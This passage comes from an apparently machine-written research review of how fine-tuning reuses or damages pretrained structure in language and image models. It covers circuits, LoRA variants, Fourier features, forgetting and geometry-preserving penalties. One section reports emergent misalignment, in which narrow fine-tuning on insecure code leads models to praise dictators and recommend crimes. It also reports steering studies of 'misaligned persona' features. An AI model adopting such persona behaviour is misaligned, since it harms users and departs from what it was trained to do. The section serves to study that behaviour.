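| Two-step arithmetic and the combined circuits of its two parts | 69 | 259 | 470 |

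Circuits for different tasks share about half of their 100 strongest edges. A task's circuits before and after fine-tuning would therefore have to share well over half to show that fine-tuning reused a mechanism specific to that task.

The conflict with Prakash and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Pythia got most of these problems wrong before fine-tuning, so a faithful circuit from that stage mainly reproduces wrong answers. The new edges may therefore mean that the model acquired a method it had lacked rather than discarded one that worked. Quite possibly, fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism when the model already has a good one and rewires components when it doesn't.

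Node and edge changes became smaller as training went on, so the circuit was settling, though not necessarily near where it started.

### Giving more LoRA capacity to the layers that rewire

Wang and colleagues also tested whether circuit changes can guide training. Their method, CircuitLoRA, compares the circuits before and after fine-tuning, picks the five layers with the most edge changes, and gives them higher-rank LoRA updates. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one setting of the method.

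| Method | Share of parameters trained | Addition/subtraction up to 300 | Multiplication/division | Sequences | Least common multiples | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 18.3 | 39.75 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 79.2 | 95.75 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 100.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 everywhere | 0.88% | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| Rank 32 in five random layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
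| Rank 32 in the five chosen layers, 8 elsewhere | 0.72% | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |

Across these tasks and four other number ranges for addition and subtraction, CircuitLoRA beat rank-16 LoRA by an average of 2.46 percentage points. It beat the version with randomly chosen layers by about 4 points, which suggests the choice of layers matters.

Differences in learning rate could explain some of the gain over ordinary LoRA. On sequences, where CircuitLoRA gained most, the researchers trained the chosen layers at twice the rate they used for LoRA. On least common multiples, the two rates were equal and the gain was 1.4 points. On multiplication and division, the chosen layers had a lower rate than LoRA and the gain was 0.5 points. The tasks with small gains also had less room to improve, so the pattern isn't conclusive. The comparison with random layers would avoid this problem if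 both versions used the same learning rates, but the researchers don't list separate rates for the random version.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

Wang and colleagues tracked changes in which connections affect the output, whereas most of the studies in earlier sections tracked how far activations moved. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* tests a version of the assumption that the layers that moved most are the ones that learned the task.

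The researchers applied full fine-tuning to GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They used two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. For each layer, they measured how much the attention patterns had changed. They also identified the 400 most important edges in the fine-tuned model and added up the scores of those edges within each layer.

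The layers that changed most, as measured by attention patterns or the CKA scores given earlier, were mostly not the most important ones. Importance was also concentrated in fewer layers than attention changes were. On a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (spread equally across layers), importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, consistently lower than attention changes. The researchers describe change and importance as only weakly correlated, but they base this on comparing the profiles across layers and don't report a correlation coefficient.

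The importance scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them with real patching. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring edges reduced performance by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random edges. The highest-scoring edges therefore matter more than average, but they can't be the only ones that matter, because corrupting random edges also did a lot of damage.

Despite the mismatch, the heavily changed layers may still have learned something, because the scores measure what the fine-tuned model relies on, not what fine-tuning changed. An early layer that recognises names may be essential to question answering before and after training without changing at all. The reuse view predicts layers like this. A small change in an important layer could also account for most of what the model learned, yet be hard to detect with a similarity score.

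A similarity score can therefore show which layers' representations changed, but not which layers' weight changes produced the new ability. To test this directly, researchers could copy one layer's fine-tuned weights into the original model and measure how much of the ability it gains. They could also restore that layer's original weights in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the ability it loses. Layers may work only in combination, so researchers would need to test groups of them as well.

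Reuse can also cause interference. In the same study, fine-tuning on one task usually reduced performance on tasks of a different kind, and the drop tended to be larger when the tasks shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning improved performance on the other task in all nine combinations tested, by 2 to 84 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing almost any part of a network might reduce such losses, though, so the experiment needs a control that freezes an equal number of randomly chosen components.

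### Sharper Fourier features in Llama

A visible improvement in old features is not necessarily the cause of better performance, as a study of month arithmetic shows most clearly. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model was always right when the month number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but it answered only 36.3 per cent of the 1,074 questions correctly.

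Earlier work had found that the model solves such questions with Fourier features, which represent a number n as a point on a circle:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

The period T is how far one counts before returning to the same point. With a period of 10, the numbers 4 and 14 share a point, so the circle encodes the last digit. Several circles with different periods can together identify a number. Llama uses periods suited to ordinary decimal addition, such as 2, 5 and 10, even for months, which repeat every 12.

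Todd and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on questions with sums up to 24, which raised overall accuracy to 71.9 per cent. At layer 18, the Fourier features for the sum became sharper. Their fit to ideal circles, measured as the share of variance explained, rose by an average of 0.23 for the decimal periods and by only about 0.04 for other periods. LoRA seems to have strengthened features the model had learned in pretraining.

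The researchers tested this by running both models on each question and replacing part of the original model's activation at layer 18 with the fine-tuned model's.

- Replacing only the Fourier coordinates that encode the month and the offset raised accuracy from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. A random set of directions of the same size also had almost no effect.
- Replacing the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

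Most of the gain therefore passed through a small part of the activation, but not through the Fourier coordinates that the researchers patched. LoRA sharpened existing features, but its other changes affected the answers more.

The result doesn't fully rule out the sharpening view. The 0.23 increase was for features encoding the sum, but the patched coordinates encode the two numbers being added, so the sum could contribute more than this test shows. The original model may also not benefit from cleaner coordinates while the rest of the activation still reflects its old calculation. The 16 directions could also be old features that the probes didn't cover. One could test this by removing those directions from the original model on easy questions that it always answers correctly. If accuracy collapsed, the model was already using them before fine-tuning.

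The adapter changed only the MLP in layer 3, so the weights of layer 18 were the same before and after training. A similarity score at layer 18 would still have detected a real change, even though none of the learning took place there. Adapters in layers up to about 14 corrected most errors on sums from 25 to 36, while adapters in later layers hardly helped.

Todd and colleagues then trained a second adapter without using the model's answers. The objective only rewarded moving the Fourier features for the month and the offset closer to ideal circles. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, slightly higher than with ordinary training. Sharpening these features was therefore a useful training target, but patching them from this adapter didn't recover its gain either, so the training must have also changed other parts of the activations.

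In another experiment, the model had to break lines of text at a consistent width. It represented the number of characters since the last line break as a position along a helix.

| Model | Fit to an ideal helix | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| LoRA trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| LoRA trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

The adapter with the much cleaner helix made larger errors than the one trained on the task. Patching the helix coordinates from either adapter into the original model reduced its error only from 13.5 to 12.9. The match between a feature and its ideal shape is therefore a poor measure of how much fine-tuning improved the model.

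Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, report a similar link between training and geometry. Their task has a hidden rule that reverses without warning, and a model has to infer the change from its mistakes. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task made the direction that encodes the rule about 33 per cent more consistent across situations. Training for a more consistent geometry in the higher layers made successful inference 2.7 times as common. Todd and colleagues' results show why this doesn't prove that the improved geometry produces the better answers.

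### Emergent misalignment and existing personas

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task changes behaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code in training as material for a security course. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from what the model learned from the context. One proposal is that training strengthens a harmful persona that the model can already represent.

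The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this proposal with evidence from sparse autoencoders. Training on incorrect answers in many domains activated "misaligned persona" features, and a toxic persona feature was especially influential. Strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. Further training on a small amount of harmless data could also reverse the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to alignment.

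Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas (characters that users ask a model to play to get around its rules). It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers in up to 62 per cent of cases, and could bring the rate of such answers in misaligned models nearly back to normal.

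These interventions are better evidence of reuse than high feature similarity. If strengthening one direction in an unmodified model produces the behaviour, the later layers must already be able to turn that direction into harmful answers. Suppressing the direction in the fine-tuned model shows that the acquired behaviour depends on it too. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes it plausible that the features originated in pretraining, but the matching text didn't necessarily create them.

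Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the persona subspace before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the instruction described the speaker. In each of four domains, he kept the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions.

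The average overlap between domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the value for random directions. This ratio is less impressive than it seems, because a similar comparison of writing styles gave a higher overlap of 0.801. However, about 82 per cent of the shared persona structure lay outside the corresponding style structure, so the two differ.

Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4 per cent of cases. But removing them during training also prevented the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that these directions spread misalignment from one topic to others.

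The evidence from the first training step is weaker. Nadaf calculated how far the first update would shift the model's preference from aligned towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. The shift was larger for insecure code than for the same code presented as educational, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect they shared. After adjusting for the size of the update, ordinary harmless conversation pushed the model further in that direction than insecure code did. The final models did not show the expected pattern either, because those trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers slightly more often than those trained on insecure code.

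He also measured this preference at six checkpoints over 375 steps. The first step predicted which questions would shift most, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, and the relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at the end. On this measure, most of the change happened very early. The score doesn't track the direction of the LoRA update, which could still have changed later without a matching change in the score.

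Nadaf started with an instruction-tuned model, so the persona directions could come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining. All his measurements also come from this one model. His results support the claim that the harmful fine-tuning reused existing structure, but the wider claim that pretraining created that structure rests more on the work of Vetter and colleagues.

Fine-tuning may also strengthen a harmful persona while damaging the model's other personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift, in which the assistant moves towards harmful characters, from a collapse, in which the model becomes less able to keep different characters apart. To separate the two, the researchers propose an experiment that would combine harmful fine-tuning with a second objective that preserves how the original model answers questionnaires as many different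 personas. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, the shift could happen without the collapse.

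## When fine-tuning damages pretrained structure

Fine-tuned models often reuse pretrained mechanisms but can still get worse at tasks they previously did well. Several studies link this damage to changes in the model's internal geometry, and some researchers have tried to prevent it by preserving that geometry. Models that change less tend to forget less, but this correlation alone doesn't show that the smaller change causes the reduced forgetting.

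### Features that stop matching the output head

An influential early explanation comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analyse a network with two linear layers,

f(x) = v·Bx

where B turns an input x into a short list of features, and the vector v, called the output head, combines them into a prediction. Pretraining supplies B, but v starts at zero or at random numbers because the task is new. If the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², its gradient with respect to B is

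(f(x) − y) v xᵀ

A training step of size η on x therefore changes the features of another input u by −η(f(x) − y)(x·u)v. If u is perpendicular to every training input, x·u is always zero, so the features of u never change. But the head adapts to the changing features of the training inputs and ends up poorly matched to the unchanged features of u.

Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the network has one feature, which pretraining has set to x₁ + x₂. The ideal head multiplies this feature by v = 2. Every training input has x₂ = 0.

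- Training only the head gives v = 2, which is right for all inputs.
- Training both layers from v = 0 increases v and the feature's weight on x₁ together. With very small steps, v² minus the square of that weight stays at −1, so training ends with a weight of 1.60 and v = 1.25. Their product is 2, as the training data require. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, so the network predicts 1.25 for the input (0, 1) instead of 2.

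Early stopping doesn't help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never gets near 2. Training the head first does, because the error is already zero when the lower layer becomes trainable, so the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, which applies when the pretrained features are good, the initial head is poorly matched to them, and the training data leave some directions uncovered.

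They then tested the idea on image classifiers. The table gives average accuracy on six familiar test sets and ten shifted ones.

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the head, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest for a network trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5 per cent, head-only training 79.7 and the two-step method 80.7. Full fine-tuning beat head-only training on only two of the ten shifted sets, both of which closely replicate the training data. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen using the shifted test data, full fine-tuning reached 61.3 per cent, against 67.1 for head-only training.

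Measurements of the features fit the theory less closely. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as predicted, but shifted images still moved 89 per cent as far. Training the head before fine-tuning the whole network cut both movements by a factor of 17 to 19. It also produced a better head, so the experiment can't show whether the better head or the smaller movement improved accuracy. Training only the head doesn't move the features at all, yet it did worse than the two-step method, so the least movement didn't give the best results.

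Later work also finds that fine-tuning can hurt accuracy on shifted data, but suggests that a mismatched head isn't the only cause. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on ImageNet photographs lowered its accuracy on artistic renditions of the same classes from 77.7 to 71.3 per cent. Its accuracy on a close replica of ImageNet rose from 61.9 to 71.7 per cent. They built the classification head from CLIP's own text embeddings, so it matched the features reasonably well from the start. A mismatched head may not explain damage from instruction tuning either, since a language model usually keeps its pretrained output layer.

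### Higher learning rates at the same training loss

Fine-tuning can damage a language model by different amounts even when the model learns the new data equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train four pretrained models with about 1 billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations with an assistant, each at several learning rates. At any given training loss, checkpoints from runs with higher learning rates scored worse on six tests of general ability.

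Their activations had also changed more. For each checkpoint, the researchers found the subspace in which the activations varied most and measured the average angle between it and the pretrained model's. The angle grew with the learning rate, again at equal training loss. In Gemma 3, it correlated almost perfectly with the change in SAE features. The researchers also tried CKA but found it too noisy during training to be useful.

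Most of the difference between learning rates appeared in the first steps, which fits the early changes that Chopra found in Gemma 3. Rofin and colleagues examined individual steps to find out why. Doubling a step roughly doubled how far the activations turned but less than doubled the reduction in loss. For example, if a step of size α turns the activations by α and lowers the loss by 2α − α², the turn per unit of loss reduction is 1/(2 − α), which is 0.53 for a step of 0.1 and 0.67 for a step of 0.5. Reaching the same loss with the larger steps would then require about 27 per cent more turning.

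Equal training loss across the runs doesn't rule out the size of the weight update as a trivial explanation for the extra forgetting, although the researchers argue that it does. Two models can have the same loss at very different distances from the starting weights, and a high learning rate may simply have moved the model further. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss and equal update sizes would test whether update size explains the extra forgetting.

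They reproduced the effect in a much simpler network, which computes

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + … + u₁₀₀v₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Each coordinate counts as one feature. The pretrained network uses roughly features 23 to 66, while the new task needs only features up to 45. There are fewer training examples than coordinates, so many solutions fit the data perfectly. Training with small steps kept much of the pretrained weight on the features the new task didn't need, while training with large steps fitted the data just as well but erased more of that weight.

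In the toy model, the learning rate alone can determine how much old structure survives. The model can't show that losing geometry causes a loss of ability, because a feature's weight is both how the network represents the feature and how it uses it. In the language models, a higher learning rate increased both drift and forgetting, so the drift may cause the forgetting or may just be another effect of the learning rate.

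### Models that are harder to fine-tune after longer pretraining

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how much pretraining the model has had. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction following, and about 2 per cent lower on a science test, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its performance had fallen to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

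A 7-billion-weight OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens did not show the effect. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the small model showed it beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. The larger model may be immune, or it may not have trained long enough relative to its size.

In a more controlled experiment, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary text, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Longer pretraining therefore made the models more sensitive to changes in their weights, including random ones.

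A standard approximation helps explain this sensitivity. If pretraining has ended near a minimum of its loss, a small weight change Δ raises that loss by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, or its curvature. A change of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while the same change along a direction with curvature 1 raises it by only 0.005. The largest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness.

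Rofin and colleagues propose that pretraining makes models sharper because developers lower the learning rate towards the end. In gradient descent on the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature and η is the learning rate, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w grows without limit if h exceeds 2/η. A large learning rate therefore drives the weights out of narrow valleys where a smaller one would let them settle. The researchers used sensitivity to noise as a proxy for sharpness. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, this sensitivity stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant, then rose rapidly when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting and changes in the activations after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

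Despite the striking timing, the researchers' one direct test failed to show that lowering the learning rate affects sharpness. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once lowering it to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed a similar course in both runs and, if anything, decreased slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that a switch to different training text disturbed it, and they don't claim causation.

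Springer and colleagues' small models all ended pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. The final learning rate can't explain that difference, although longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

### Whether LoRA protects earlier abilities

LoRA's reputation for causing less forgetting comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024). In its experiments on mathematics and code, models trained with LoRA learned less than fully fine-tuned models but also forgot less. Full fine-tuning produced weight updates with a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical LoRA adapters. Together, these results suggested that a low rank protects the model.

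Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, challenge that conclusion. They note that the earlier study compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned the new task best. They trained at many learning rates and plotted forgetting against learning for every checkpoint they evaluated, including intermediate ones. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2 small, some fully fine-tuned checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off for Llama-2-7B on mathematics. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, they reproduced the 2024 result.

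Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if the developer lowers its learning rate. Among the LoRA runs, higher ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank protected the model.

Liu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that LoRA forgets less even at equal task performance. But that comparison may be unfair, because full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might have reached the same score with less forgetting. Sweeping the learning rate for both methods on Shuttleworth and colleagues' tasks would settle whether this explains the conflict.

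Full fine-tuning had this advantage when it used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) as pretraining. Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 with AdamW, the usual choice, and another with a newer optimiser called Muon. Each model had the best trade-off when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it. The two optimisers also produced different geometry, with sparser activations in the AdamW model. The researchers argue that an optimiser's updates suit the curvature of models it has trained. Their derivation depends on simplifying assumptions, but the experiment shows that the damage depends on how an update fits the pretrained model and not just on its rank.

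### When LoRA stops protecting the first task

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni et al., 2026) derives conditions under which LoRA no longer protects against forgetting. In its model, a student network with ten hidden units learns to copy a teacher network with five. The student then learns from a second teacher, either with full fine-tuning or with a LoRA adapter on its first layer. Each task has its own output head, and the first task's head stays frozen during the second task, so any forgetting must come from changes in the shared first layer.

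For very large inputs, the researchers can calculate the whole course of training exactly, because the errors depend only on a small set of overlaps, such as how closely each student unit aligns with each teacher unit.

Whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning depends on when the second task starts. Early in training, the student's units haven't yet divided the teacher's features between them. If the switch happens then, full fine-tuning turns the units towards the second teacher and quickly damages performance on the first task, while LoRA preserves more of their alignment with the first teacher. With longer training, individual units come to represent particular teacher features. A LoRA adapter added after this specialisation reuses those units and causes as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

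A low rank limits how many directions the adapter can change, but doesn't prevent it from changing those the first task needs. Before specialisation, raising the rank above five, the number of features in the teacher, barely improved learning of the second task, but forgetting kept increasing. Under the same conditions, forgetting was worst for moderately similar tasks, which share enough features to interfere with each other but not enough for the first task's features to work for both.

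To protect part of the geometry, Marchetta and colleagues then ranked the hidden units' importance by the size of their weights in the first task's head, froze the most important units and let the adapter change only the rest. At the same level of success on the second task, this greatly reduced forgetting, including after specialisation. Protecting random units or the least important ones was much less effective.

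This is the clearest evidence in this area that preserving structure causes retention, because the comparison with random units rules out a general benefit from training less of the network. Retention came from keeping the particular units that the old task used, which is closer to preserving use than to preserving shape. Masking also reduced forgetting in a small digit classifier and in ResNet-18, an image network that learned 50 classes of photographs and then 10 more.

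It is unclear whether large language models are on the specialised or unspecialised side of the transition. The researchers consider the unspecialised case realistic because developers usually stop training at a target performance, but trillions of tokens of pretraining could well produce specialised components. The researchers also warn against applying the model's numerical predictions to large networks. Still, the theory offers a reason why experiments on LoRA and forgetting might disagree.

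*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that penalizing changes to the adapter improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with plain LoRA.

### Anchoring the leading singular directions

Weakening intruder dimensions repairs some damage after training. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead proposes a way to prevent damage during training. For each pretrained matrix W₀, the method stores the leading k = 768 output and input singular vectors, U and V, and adds a penalty to the loss:

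λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

All weights remain trainable, but the penalty discourages changes to how the matrix maps its leading input directions to its leading output directions. The researchers argue that this block is worth protecting because it overlaps with directions to which the loss is sensitive. In the first attention layer, the top 5 per cent of the matrix, as defined by its leading directions, held about 20 per cent of the squared gradient, which is a disproportionate share but still a minority.

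The penalty does slightly less than its name implies. It limits mixing among the protected directions, but not between them and the other directions. In the earlier two-direction example, where the off-diagonal entries turned the leading vector by 32 degrees, the penalty with k = 1 would be zero. The method still reduced the rotation of leading vectors through most layers of the models tested.

The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematical benchmarks and six others covering general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and safety. They also tested dynamic fine-tuning, which scales each token's training signal by the probability the model already assigns it.

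| Model | Tests | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Rotation-preserving | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | mathematics | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| | other | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| | other | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | mathematics | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 25.9 |
| | other | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 |

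On the non-mathematical tests, the penalty prevented about half of a small drop in average score for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and about a quarter of a larger drop for the 3-billion-parameter one. Llama's average rose by nearly the same amount with and without the penalty. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning persisted after a later stage of reinforcement learning, when the penalised version of each of the three models had the highest average on these tests.

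These results show that the penalty can reduce forgetting, but not that it does so by preserving the geometry of the activations. Dynamic fine-tuning fits that explanation poorly. It moved the average hidden state further from the starting model than the other three methods in the study did, yet on both Qwen models it kept more general ability than the rotation-preserving method. It may have forgotten less because it also learned less mathematics, but in that case the amount learned predicts forgetting better than the amount of drift does. The average hidden state is a crude measure that misses most changes in shape. A more direct test of the method would apply an equally strong penalty to randomly chosen directions.

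### Limiting how far CLIP's representations move

Morelli and colleagues intervened directly on CLIP's activations. They fine-tuned its image network on ImageNet and compared ordinary training with three ways of keeping the network close to the starting model.

- Weight averaging, a method known as WiSE-FT, takes the average of the original and fine-tuned weights after training.
- A distance penalty adds the squared movement of each image's final activation to the loss, which directly rewards preservation in place.
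- An SAE penalty uses a dictionary trained on the original CLIP. It discourages movements that the dictionary can't express and features that were inactive for that image before fine-tuning. Features that were already active can still become stronger or weaker.

The table shows the geometry of the resulting models and their accuracy on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it. Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the old dictionary does not reconstruct. A value above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than a constant guess.

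| Model | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Original features kept | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Weight averaging | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Distance penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE penalty | 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

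Ordinary fine-tuning made the old dictionary useless. The CKA of 0.40 is also far below the 0.94 or more that Zhao and colleagues found in a large instruction-tuned language model. Weight averaging only partly restored the geometry, while both penalties kept it almost unchanged by this measure. The model with the distance penalty gained more than 14 points on ImageNet with a CKA of 1.00, so CKA evidently does not capture what the network learned.

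The distance penalty acts directly on the activations and raised accuracy on shifted images by 5.4 points, which is fairly good evidence that limiting how far activations move improves that accuracy. This result doesn't show that the gain comes from preserving the representation's shape, because the penalty also restricts the weight updates and penalizes a harmless rotation as much as a harmful distortion. A penalty that allowed rotations could help separate these effects.

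Preserving more of the pretrained structure also didn't improve accuracy much. Weight averaging, which had a CKA of 0.83 and kept fewer than half of the original features, did almost as well on shifted images as the two penalties. The accuracy figures for weight averaging and ordinary fine-tuning come from earlier papers, so they may not be for exactly the models whose geometry Morelli and colleagues measured. If the comparison holds, most of the benefit comes from avoiding severe distortion, and keeping every feature adds little. The main advantage of the SAE penalty is that researchers can still use the original dictionary to interpret the fine-tuned model.

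Preserving the pretrained geometry can hurt performance when the original model is bad at the task. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, original CLIP scored only 11.0 on images from the shifted test set. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 35.6, and fine-tuning with the distance penalty raised it to 34.7. The SAE penalty, which lets existing features change in strength, averaged 38.1, though its score varied by 1.6 points between runs. Kumar and colleagues' theory likewise predicts that fine-tuning does more harm than head-only training only when the pretrained features are already good.
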